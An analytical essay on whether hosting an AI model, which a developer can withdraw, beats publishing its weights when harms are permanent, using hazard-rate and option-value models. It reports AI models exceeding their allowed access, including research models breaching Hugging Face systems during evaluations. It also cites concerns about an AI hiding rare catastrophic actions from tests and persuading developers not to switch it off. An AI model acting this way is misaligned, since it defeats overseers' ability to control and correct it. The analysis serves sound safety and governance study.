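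On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

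The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the United States, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which online finance relies on.

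Switching to the newer standards protects what people send and sign afterwards. If the companies are right about those standards, someone who learned the methods could not use them to read a message that had only ever been encrypted under them. Attacks on systems that still use the weak algorithms could recur until the systems' owners replaced those algorithms. In this respect the weaknesses resemble the flaw behind WannaCry, which attackers could no longer exploit on a computer once it was repaired.

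Switching to a new encryption algorithm cannot protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded. An eavesdropper who copied a company's encrypted traffic in 2024 still has the copy, and it stays encrypted with the old algorithm whatever the company does to its own systems. If weaknesses in that algorithm eventually let someone decrypt the copy, its contents can never be secret again. The harm depends on the secret. A bank can replace a leaked card number, but a patient can't get a new genome, and an informant whose name comes out may be killed. Switching also can't recover anything attackers steal before the switch is complete.

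The public doesn't know whether recorded messages are at risk. Some cryptographic algorithms keep messages secret, while others produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published software. A forged signature is useful mainly against people who still accept signatures of that type, so if the weaknesses affect only signatures, switching quickly to another algorithm could prevent most of the damage. If they affect secrecy, switching may be too late to protect messages that someone recorded years ago. The companies also haven't disclosed how much computing power an attack would need, so outsiders can't tell how practical one would be.

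The methods are knowledge that could leak. Both of Sunstein's principles seem to fit the response so far. Withholding the methods preserves the option to publish them later, whereas the companies could never take them back once published. Switching away from the vulnerable algorithms early guards against the worst case, and people can do it without knowing how likely that case is. The option to withhold may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and everyone now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. A leak would do less harm to each system that switches in the meantime. But switching doesn't protect messages that were encrypted with a vulnerable algorithm and that someone has already recorded. If their contents still matter in 2035, a leak then could be as damaging as one in 2027.

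## What is withdrawal worth if the harm cannot be undone?

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, but withdrawal does nothing for people who have already died. Someone might therefore conclude that, when the feared harm is permanent, publishing a model's weights is no worse than hosting the model. This indifference argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The feared harm is permanent.
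2. The harm can happen under hosted deployment.
3. Withdrawing the model after the harm repairs nothing.
4. Therefore, the irrevocability of an open release adds nothing to the danger.

All three premises are true of some harms, such as deaths from a pathogen that someone made with a hosted model's help. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer can withdraw a model before any harm has happened, or after one harm and before the next. The argument would work only if withdrawal always came too late, and the permanence of the harm doesn't show that it does.

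Withdrawing a product can prevent further permanent harm even when it cannot undo the harm already done. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. Regulators let the other aircraft keep flying. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, and within days regulators around the world grounded the fleet. The grounding could not help the 346 dead, but it stopped hundreds of other aircraft with the same faulty flight-control software from flying. If regulators had grounded the fleet after the first crash, the people on the second aircraft would have lived.

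The indifference argument also leaves out the possibility that a harm that can happen in both deployment modes is more likely in one of them. Whether open release makes permanent harm more likely is a separate question, and assuming for now that it doesn't helps isolate the value of withdrawal.

### A model with three rates

The value of withdrawing an AI model depends on what happens first after deployment. The three-rate model below is an original illustration with invented numbers. It gives each of three events a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens if it has not happened yet.

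- Harm arrives at rate *h*. The clock stops when the harm becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone notices it.
- The developer withdraws the AI model, prompted by a warning, at rate *r*. After an open release *r* is zero, since the developer can't recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms.
- Protective measures, such as a vaccine or a software patch, end the danger at rate *s*. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* has an event of this kind in mind when it recommends against open release of AI systems that make bioweapons much easier to build, at least until defences are strong enough or other steps in making a weapon are hard enough.

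Both *h* and *s* are the same in the two deployment modes, so any difference in the results comes from withdrawal alone.

For a one-shot harm, all that matters is whether it comes before both withdrawal and protection. Because the rates are constant, the probability that it does is the harm's share of the total rate, which is *h* / (*h* + *s*) after an open release and *h* / (*h* + *r* + *s*) under hosting.

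A repeatable harm can occur more than once before the danger ends, so the expected number of harms is the harm rate *h* multiplied by the average length of the dangerous period. That period averages 1/*s* after an open release, which gives *h*/*s* expected harms, and 1/(*r* + *s*) under hosting, which gives *h*/(*r* + *s*).

Suppose that, on average, protection takes ten years to arrive (*s* = 0.1 a year) and a host withdraws its model after one year (*r* = 1). The table compares a slow harm, which arrives on average once in fifty years (*h* = 0.02), with a fast one, which arrives once in six months (*h* = 2).

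| | Open release | Hosted deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot harm, slow** | 16.7% probability | 1.8% probability |
| **One-shot harm, fast** | 95% probability | 65% probability |
| **Repeatable harm, slow** | 0.2 expected events | 0.018 expected events |
| **Repeatable harm, fast** | 20 expected events | 1.8 expected events |

If the host never withdraws its model, *r* is zero and hosting has no advantage. The slow one-shot harm then has a probability of 16.7% in both modes, as the indifference argument implies. With *r* = 1, hosting reduces the probability of this harm to about a ninth of that, even though the harm is just as permanent.

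### Why speed matters only for one-shot harms

Withdrawal shortens the average period of danger from ten years to about eleven months. A harm that comes once in fifty years has some chance of striking in ten years but very little in eleven months, so withdrawal greatly reduces the risk. A harm that comes every six months will probably strike within either period. If it is a one-shot harm, preventing another nine years of use after it has struck avoids no further damage.

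If the harm is repeatable, those nine years matter a lot, because about eighteen more attacks would occur in them. Whether the harm is slow or fast, an open release leads to eleven times as many expected events, because the dangerous period is eleven times as long and the monthly risk is the same. Suppose each attack kills a thousand people. In the fast case, about 20,000 people die after an open release and about 1,800 under hosting. Although the deaths are permanent, the ability to withdraw the model still prevents most of them.

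When a harm can happen more than once, the first occurrence can warn a host to withdraw its model before a long series follows. If a host gets no earlier warning but always withdraws its model immediately after the first attack, the expected number of attacks falls from 20 to 0.95 in the fast case. In the slow case it falls only from 0.2 to 0.17, because a second attack was unlikely anyway.

As one-shot harms get faster, withdrawal loses value more gradually than the ratios suggest. Hosting cuts the probability of the fast harm by only about a third, but that is 31 percentage points, compared with 15 for the slow harm. With these values of *r* and *s*, the percentage-point reduction is largest for a harm that arrives at a rate of about once every three years, whose probability falls from 77% to 23%. If the harm would end civilisation, the percentage-point reduction matters, not the ratio,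 so a developer can have a strong reason to stay able to withdraw its model even if the harm is fairly fast.

Many feared harms, including engineered pandemics, fall between the one-shot and repeatable extremes. Suppose attackers start a pandemic every six months on average, and each has a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. The rate of civilisation-ending pandemics is then 0.2 a year, and the probability of one is 67% after an open release and 15% under hosting. Frequent attacks therefore defeat the case for withdrawal only if the attacks that end civilisation are also frequent.

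### What the withdrawal rate depends on

The rate *r* is the number of warnings per year multiplied by the fraction the developer acts on. A rate of one a year could mean that four warnings arrive each year and the developer acts on one in four. If it acted on one in forty, *r* would be 0.1, and the probability of the slow one-shot harm under hosting would rise from 1.8% to 9.1%.

A developer can switch off a model within hours, but it can take far longer to notice a danger and decide that it is serious enough to disappoint millions of customers. Anthropic received the June order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m., and at 10:29 that evening ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) carried the Associated Press report that they were down.

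OpenAI had several warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during security tests in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen models using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. In this case *r* was close to zero, because the company missed some warnings and did not act on others. This is discouraging for hosted deployment, since stopping a test should be much easier than withdrawing a product customers depend on.

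Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the breach OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, although the company said it was also responding to the growing capabilities of its models. The disclosure was useful to others too. Anthropic said afterwards that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations. A developer can therefore get a warning from a competitor's near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't) if the competitor publishes it.

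Near misses can also make people complacent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Case studies of disasters can show how organisations come to ignore warnings, but not how often they do, because they leave out the cases where people heeded a warning and prevented a disaster.

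Monitoring gives a host warnings that the developer of a published model would never receive. Anthropic, for example, announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It is also drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it.

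For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. That would be early enough to prevent repeat attacks. But if a single attack could do all the harm, a developer would have to act on the jailbreak's severity score alone, before anyone had used it in an attack.

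Acting that early means acting on weak evidence, and the June order shows why companies resist it. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new deployments. It had a point, since this jailbreak had revealed nothing that other models couldn't do. But a developer that waits for conclusive evidence may not get it until the harm has happened. Some false alarms are tolerable because a host can reverse the withdrawal too, as Anthropic did.

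A host can also respond to a doubtful warning with something milder than withdrawal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. The list comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which argues that developers must be able to withdraw features or whole models quickly, because even good governance is unlikely to eliminate every risk before deployment. Developers probably act on a larger share of warnings when they can use milder corrections, because managers have reason to put off a costly shutdown but can suspend one suspicious account or switch off one feature at little cost.

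Developers can produce warnings themselves by retesting deployed models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that people may discover capabilities in a model after it is deployed, or improve the model by methods such as fine-tuning. A model that could not plan an attack in January might be able to in June with better tools, and the January test result would then be out of date.

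Tests before release can't exclude such surprises. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a later test showed that the model could help them, Anthropic could restrict or withdraw it. A developer that had published its model's weights could do little after such a result except warn people.

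### Does small misuse come before large misuse?

Developers can also try to learn about dangers while the stakes are low. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* describes pilots of new uses with a few customers, usage limits, and reviews of safety incidents, all meant to help the company learn before larger launches. This works only if small deployments reveal the dangers that matter in large ones.

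Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) relied on a similar expectation in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Discussing OpenAI's policy in April 2025, he called biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a developer offers through an interface and can withdraw "if clearly misused". He reasoned that people would probably misuse such a model on a small scale, and be noticed, before anyone misused it on a large scale.

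In the three-rate model, Stein-Perlman's expectation means that *r* is much higher than *h*. Whether withdrawal is likely to come before a large harm depends on the ratio of these rates, whatever the absolute size of *h*. With *h* = 0.02 and *r* = 1, warnings that lead to withdrawal arrive at fifty times the rate of large harms. With *h* = 2 and *r* = 1, they arrive at half the rate, so a large harm will probably come first. But *r* may rise with *h*. If more misuse of the model made large harms more frequent, small incidents would presumably become more frequent too. With *h* = 2 and *r* = 100, the ratio is fifty to one again, and the probability of a one-shot harm under hosting is 2% instead of 65%.

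One reply to Stein-Perlman is that the largest harms may come with no warning. Losses from some hazards, such as earthquakes, are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, suggests that losses from AI could become heavy-tailed too. Incidents per unit of use seem to be getting rarer, while the largest loss a single incident could cause seems to be growing. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, from which nobody could have learned much about attacks on power grids.

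*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models mathematically how such losses might arise. In its model, a quantity that governs an AI system's behaviour fluctuates at random near a threshold, and when it crosses the threshold, the system jumps into a much more harmful state. If AI systems behave like this, a long period without incident is weak evidence of safety, because the system may have been close to the threshold all along. It is unknown whether they do, and the paper notes how little data about AI risk exists.

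Even when incident sizes have a heavy tail, a smaller incident can serve as a warning before a huge one happens. Suppose that one incident in a thousand is huge, meaning at least a thousand times as large as the smallest, and that a host withdraws its model after one in ten of the others. If protective measures play no part, the chance that a huge incident comes before withdrawal is about 1%. With an even heavier tail, in which one incident in 32 is that large, the chance is about 24%. (Both tails are power laws. The share of incidents at least *x* times as large as the smallest is 1/*x* in the first case and 1/√*x* in the second.)

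This calculation assumes that small and large incidents come from the same source, which may not be true. Careless amateurs could be responsible for most small misuse, while a disciplined group planning one large attack avoids attention. Better safeguards might stop the amateurs but not the experts, which would reduce the warnings more than the danger. The host would then see fewer incidents and could easily overestimate how much safer the model had become.

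Stein-Perlman recognised part of this problem. OpenAI had proposed to count the rarity of known jailbreaks in past deployments as evidence that its safeguards were robust. He doubted that this revealed much about whether a sophisticated team could repeatedly get around a new model's safeguards, particularly if misuse by one team would already be unacceptable. He also warned that a future AI system might deliberately take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would occur during testing. His optimism about warnings was therefore limited to people misusing AI and doesn't carry over to an AI system trying to avoid detection.

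Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was also more pessimistic about misuse. He thought that safeguards against biological misuse of hosted models would probably provide only "mitigation and time", and that the time would run out if people had access for long enough. That time is still valuable if a developer uses it to look for warnings or a government uses it to prepare vaccines. Mowshowitz also described a danger that could lower *r* as it grew. A sufficiently persuasive AI system might convince people, including its developer, that they had no reason to stop it, so the developer would no longer want to switch it off even though it still could.

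*Preparing for a warning shot* takes a middle position, finding it increasingly plausible that partial or ambiguous signals will precede an AI catastrophe, but not claiming that they are likely or would be enough. This seems the most reasonable expectation for misuse by people. It puts *r* above zero but well below the rate at which signals arrive, because people can explain away an ambiguous signal, as OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have done in June.

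### Where the indifference argument succeeds

The indifference argument is nearly right about one-shot harms that come much faster than any warning. If the average wait for such a harm were one week, its probability would be 99.8% after an open release and 97.9% under hosting, with *r* and *s* as in the table. But a developer that expected this should not deploy the model in either mode, so the argument would not justify open release.

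A host gets nothing from the ability to withdraw its model if it would never do so, whether because nobody is watching for misuse or because the managers are unwilling to lose the revenue. A developer that gives this ability as its reason for hosting should therefore be able to say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model.

The argument also holds when an attacker needs the model only briefly. Suppose someone gets a crucial answer in March, works alone in a laboratory, and releases a pathogen in December. Withdrawing the model in June would be too late, even though no one has died yet, because the attacker already has the answer. If the attacker had to keep returning with new problems, withdrawal in June would take the help away halfway through the work.

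Being able to withdraw a model adds little if protective measures will soon end the danger anyway. If protection took about five weeks on average (*s* = 10) and the harm was slow, the probability of a one-shot harm would be 0.20% after an open release and 0.18% under hosting. This might apply to a model that is dangerous mainly because it can exploit one software flaw, if nearly everyone will soon install the fix. The developer could also wait a few weeks before publishing the weights. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours giving defenders access first rather than imposing blanket or permanent restrictions, which it warns could concentrate power and weaken resilience.

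Withdrawal also achieves little if attackers already have a stolen copy of the weights or can switch to an equally capable model. How much other models weaken the case for hosting is a separate question.

Some harms don't depend on the deployment mode because they happen while only the developer is using the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, and whose weights it quarantined afterwards. The choice between hosting a model for the public and publishing its weights therefore made no difference to Hugging Face. It would also make no difference if people permanently lost control of an AI system during its training. The ability to shut a model down is still valuable during internal use, and the developer has it whatever it plans to do with the weights later. If internal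 use causes no harm, the developer still has to decide how to deploy the model, and once it is deployed, other people can misuse it.

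## How does permanent harm change the case for waiting to learn more?

The three-rate model treated the danger of an AI model as known, but a developer choosing a deployment mode often doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. The developer may know more in a year, which is a reason to wait, or at least to choose a deployment mode that it can change later. In the 1970s, economists began to work out how much weight this kind of reason deserves when they studied building projects on land that nobody could later return to its natural state.

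### The hidden cost of an irrevocable act

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land whose future value to people is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome.

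Suppose a town can build on a wetland this decade, or wait and decide again in the next. In the first decade, building earns $1 million more than waiting. In the second, the buildings will be worth either $6 million more than the wetland or $4 million less, with equal probability, and the town will learn which before it decides again. A planner who works with averages expects the buildings to be worth $1 million more in the second decade. On that estimate, building now is worth $2 million in total and waiting to build later is worth $1 million, so the planner builds now.

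But a town that waits doesn't have to build later. If the news is good, it builds and gains $6 million. If the news is bad, it keeps the wetland and loses nothing. Waiting is worth $3 million on average, so the planner who built made a mistake.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the general result. If B is the benefit in the second period and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true, the option value is

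E[max(B if built, B if preserved)] − max(E[B if built], E[B if preserved])

The first term is what the town gets if it chooses after learning the truth, and the second is what it gets if it chooses beforehand, based on averages. In the example they are $3 million and $1 million, so the option value is $2 million. Option value can't be negative, because a town that has learned the truth can always make the choice it would have made anyway. Fisher describes option value as a conditional value of information, meaning that the information is useful only if the town hasn't built yet.

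An ordinary comparison of average gains and losses therefore leaves out a drawback of irrevocable acts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer act on anything it learns about whether to withdraw the model. But a developer can host its model, earn money from it, and decide later whether to publish the weights, whereas the town can't build on the wetland for a trial period.

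### When irreversibility makes no difference

The option value is zero if nothing the decision-maker could learn would change the choice. If the buildings would be worth either $6 million or $1 million more than the wetland, the town would build in both cases, and it would lose nothing by building before it knew which. Likewise, a developer loses something by releasing a model irrevocably only if it could later learn something that would make it want to withdraw the model.

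*The consequences of irreversibility on optimal intertemporal emission policies under uncertainty* (Dangl and Wirl, 2007) studies emissions of a pollutant that nobody can recapture, using greenhouse gases as its example. It shows that irreversibility changes the best policy only if the future impact of the emissions is uncertain. A government that knew the impact in advance would choose its emissions accordingly and would never need to take any back. When the impact is uncertain, irreversibility makes it best to emit less, whatever the concentration already in the air.

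Uncertainty justifies waiting only if new information could change the decision. Suppose a developer will publish a model if it puts the probability of serious harm below 5%. Its current estimate is 2%, and a proposed test could move that to 1% or 4%. The developer will publish either way, so it has no reason to delay for the test. There is also nothing to wait for if no feasible test could reduce the uncertainty. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, which uses Arrow and Fisher's original name for the concept, makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

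The prospect of learning can even justify less caution. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) responds to economists who had inferred from the 1974 papers that countries should cut emissions more now if they expect to learn more about the damage later. Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical model of global warming and found the opposite for most of the values they tried. This can happen because a government that gets bad news can usually respond by cutting its later emissions more, and would want to take gas back out of the air only if the news were very bad. If the news is good, it may regret the expense of having made deep cuts early.

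Economists dispute how often such exceptions arise. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that there are fewer than earlier economists had concluded, and that those that remain are rather special. In one of them, people care so much about keeping their consumption steady from year to year that the prospect of learning leads them to save less. All sides accept the original result for all-or-nothing choices. Publishing weights is close to such a choice, because a developer can't publish part of a model and later take some of it back, so the wetland is probably a safer analogy here than carbon emissions.

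### A trial that the developer can end

The wetland example assumes that the town learns more while it waits, but people may learn more about an AI model only by using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this possibility over two periods. A planner who cares about society as a whole chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to come to light.

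In a simplified version, adoption is all or nothing, and using the AI model in the first period always reveals whether it is harmful. The benefit is *b* = 1 per period, and the damage is *d* = 3 per period if the model is harmful. The planner thinks it is harmful with probability *μ*, and multiplies second-period benefits and losses by a discount factor *δ* = 0.9 because they count for a little less than earlier ones.

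If the planner can withdraw the model, adopting it has an expected value of

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The first two terms are the benefit and the expected damage in the first period. The last term is the expected value of the second period. The planner keeps the model if it has proved safe, which happens with probability 1 − *μ*, and withdraws it if it has proved harmful, which makes the second period worth zero. Adoption is worthwhile as long as the total is positive, which means *μ* must be below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9/3.9 = 0.487.

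If the planner can't withdraw the model, it stays in use in both periods whatever the planner learns. The expected value of release is then (1 + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*), which is positive only if *μ* is below *b*/*d*, or 0.333. Waiting doesn't help, because nobody learns anything unless the model is in use.

When *μ* is between 0.333 and 0.487, a trial is worthwhile only if the planner can end it. At *μ* = 0.4, the first period loses 0.2 on average. If the planner can withdraw the model, the second period gains 0.54, for a total of 0.34. If the planner can't withdraw it, the total is −0.38. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 0.72, which is the 40% chance of bad news multiplied by the net loss of 2 that withdrawal avoids and by the discount factor of 0.9.

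(The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints the first limit with *d* − *δb* in the denominator. That would put it at 0.905, but it doesn't follow from the draft's own objective. At *μ* = 0.9 the first period would lose 1.7, and the second could gain back only 0.09.)

### When the damage outlasts the model

In Gans's reversible case, withdrawal ends the damage, but in many historical cases it did not. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) mentions two of Thomas Midgley's inventions, a lead compound that made car engines run more smoothly and a refrigerant that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, but the bans couldn't cure people already poisoned by lead, and such refrigerants stay in the atmosphere for decades.

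An original extension of the simplified model captures this. Suppose that after withdrawal a share *k* of the damage continues into the second period. If the model proves harmful, withdrawing it now leaves a loss of *kd* instead of zero, so the expected value of the trial becomes

*b* − *μd* + *δ*[(1 − *μ*)*b* − *μkd*]

and the limit on *μ* becomes (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb* + *δkd*). This formula holds as long as the planner still wants to withdraw a harmful model.

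| Share of damage that persists (*k*) | Loss that withdrawal avoids after bad news | Highest *μ* at which a trial is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.487 |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.415 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.362 |
| 2/3 or more | 0 | 0.333 |

At *k* = 2/3, withdrawing a harmful model leaves damage of 2. Keeping it in use causes damage of 3 but brings a benefit of 1, so the net loss is also 2. The planner then has no reason to withdraw it, just as a government may have little reason to demolish a dam once the valley behind it has lost everything worth saving. The limit is 0.333, the same as for a model that nobody can withdraw. The ability to switch the model off is worth nothing here, so the trial needs as much caution as an irrevocable release.

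This is what is right about the indifference argument, and it depends on an assumption. The extension treats the damage as a single continuing loss, which further use prolongs but doesn't deepen. That suits a one-shot harm. If a model instead contributes to a series of attacks, each of which kills different people, further use adds new deaths to the old ones. After a bad first period, the old damage *kd* is then there whether or not the planner withdraws the model, and withdrawal always avoids the new net loss of 2. So for repeatable harms, permanence makes a trial more expensive without making withdrawal any less useful. (Compared with never deploying the model, a trial with *k* = 1 would be worthwhile only up to *μ* = 0.288.)

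Permanence matters more when the future is long. When the two periods have nearly equal weight, there is little time to enjoy a safe model or to suffer from lasting damage. If the second period stood for nine further years, without discounting, a trial with no lasting damage would be worthwhile up to *μ* = 0.83, because one bad year would be a small loss compared with the chance of nine good ones. With *k* = 1/2, the limit would be only 0.39, because half the damage would last for all nine years. A developer that justifies a trial by the long future benefits of its model therefore has to count the lasting harms over the same period.

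Better repair can restore some of the value of withdrawing a model. Gans finds that when society learns through use and can reverse adoption, reducing the size of harm makes learning about it less valuable, because there is less harm to avoid. Making harm less lasting increases the value of learning. If hospitals keep backups that let them recover quickly after an attack, switching off the attacker's model leaves less damage behind, so the ability to switch it off is worth more. In the table, reducing *k* from two thirds to a quarter raises the limit from 0.333 to 0.415.

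### Learning from use and learning with time

Six months before Gans's draft, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reached a much more cautious conclusion with a different assumption about learning. In its model, a new technology can spread through many sectors of the economy, and it may or may not lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate, and some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however few sectors use the technology.

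It is then best to adopt the technology gradually, slowly at first and faster later. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. If a disaster causes damage of one to five times a sector's output and half the sectors can't switch back, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because they assume that its capacity for damage grows with its capabilities. As they acknowledge, these durations depend on guesses about quantities that nobody has measured, so the reason for going slowly is more useful than the number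 of years.

The simplified version of Gans's model can show how much the source of learning matters. Suppose tests reveal by the end of the first period whether a model is harmful, even if nobody has used it. Waiting is now worth *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*, because the planner can deploy the model in the second period if the tests find it safe. An irrevocable release is worth more than waiting only if *μ* is below *b* / [(1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*], or 0.208. For a withdrawable model, the limit is *b* / (*d* + *δkd*), as long as *k* is no more than two thirds.

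| Highest *μ* at which it is best to deploy now | People learn only from use | People learn with time |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawable, no lasting damage | 0.487 | 0.333 |
| Withdrawable, half the damage lasts | 0.362 | 0.230 |
| Withdrawable, two thirds of the damage lasts | 0.333 | 0.208 |
| Irrevocable | 0.333 | 0.208 |

In both columns, permanent harm reduces the acceptable probability and eventually makes a withdrawable model as risky to deploy as an irrevocable one. But the columns differ for a planner who decides against deploying now. The planner can wait and expect an answer if people learn with time. If people learn only from use, waiting brings no answer, and the planner has to accept the risk or give up the benefits.

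The right-hand column also shows the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified, which an irrevocable release gives up. At *μ* = 0.3, an immediate irrevocable release has an expected value of 0.19. Without any prospect of learning, it would be better than waiting a period and then releasing, which would be worth 0.09. With tests on the way, waiting is worth 0.63. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 0.54, and a developer that overlooked it would release a model that it should have held back.

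Real tests are less reliable than this. If the tests found evidence against only half of harmful models, the limit for an irrevocable release would be 0.256 instead of 0.208. If they found evidence against only one in ten, the limit would be 0.314, almost the same as with no tests. A developer that proposes to delay a release should therefore name the tests it will run in the meantime and say how likely they are to reveal a dangerous model.

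Gans doubts that people can learn much about the harms of AI without using it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument from Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess before deployment. His argument is convincing for these harms because they depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their own assumption mainly as a simplification. They say people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use, but that early adoption may also make learning easier or increase the risk.

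The harms that are most clearly permanent are often easier to study in advance. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a developer can test it with biologists in a controlled experiment, without releasing it to the public and waiting to see whether outbreaks follow. Such an experiment can't reveal everything, because some members of the public have skills and intentions that the testers lack, but it can produce some of the important evidence before anyone is harmed.

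When harm is permanent, learning from use can lead to large losses, because the evidence may be the harm itself. In the extension, the expected loss from damage that outlasts a trial is *δμkd*. At *μ* = 0.4 and *k* = 1/2 this is 0.54, which cancels the whole expected gain from continuing to use a model that proves safe. In the most extreme case, the harm ends civilisation and nobody is left to use the evidence. Useful evidence about such harms can come only from other sources, such as laboratory tests, small-scale misuse, or near misses at other companies. Gans's model has no such early warnings, so it understates the value of hosting if they are common.

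### Trials on a small scale

A developer can try its model with a small group instead of waiting or offering it to everyone. Gans recommends small-scale experiments to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) include such trials in an economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the chance of learning something rises with the number of people in the trial, but early users raise it more than later ones. They give Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example.

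In one version of their formula, the chance of learning whether the model is safe equals the square root of the share of users in the trial, so a trial on a quarter of users has a 50% chance of success. Combined with the extension above, this shows why scale matters when harm is permanent. With *μ* = 0.4 and *k* = 1/2, a full-scale trial loses 0.20 on average, while a trial on a quarter of users loses only 0.05 in the first period. If the smaller trial succeeds, the developer either offers a safe model to everyone or withdraws a harmful one that has done a quarter of the damage it would have done in a full-scale trial, and the second period is worth 0.45 on average. If the trial reveals nothing, the developer continues it and loses another 0.05. After discounting, the whole plan is worth 0.13.

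For a harm such as a pandemic, a smaller trial would reduce the chance that the users include someone who would cause it, but wouldn't make the event less deadly. Choosing the users carefully reduces the danger further, but it also limits what the developer can learn. Trusted security companies can discover that a model finds software flaws quickly, but the developer would learn little from their behaviour about what criminals would do with it.

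An open release can't begin with a quarter of users, because any of them could pass the weights on. That makes it different from the irreversible adoption that Gans has in mind. In the full version of his model, the planner can adopt AI irreversibly in part of the economy and expand if no harm appears. For example, a country could introduce AI tutors in a few schools first, even if those schools could never go back. With the same *b*, *d* and *δ*, full adoption is best only up to *μ* = 0.208, but partial adoption is worthwhile up to about 0.375. (The draft's formula gives 0.424, but partial adoption has a negative expected value between 0.375 and 0.424, so adopting nothing is better there.)

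Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period in their analysis counts for nothing, so testing has no value. This describes a developer that must publish the weights now or never. A developer that can host the model first and publish the weights later can still learn from the hosted trial before taking the irreversible step. The trial's value then depends on whether the developer would cancel the open release if the results were bad.

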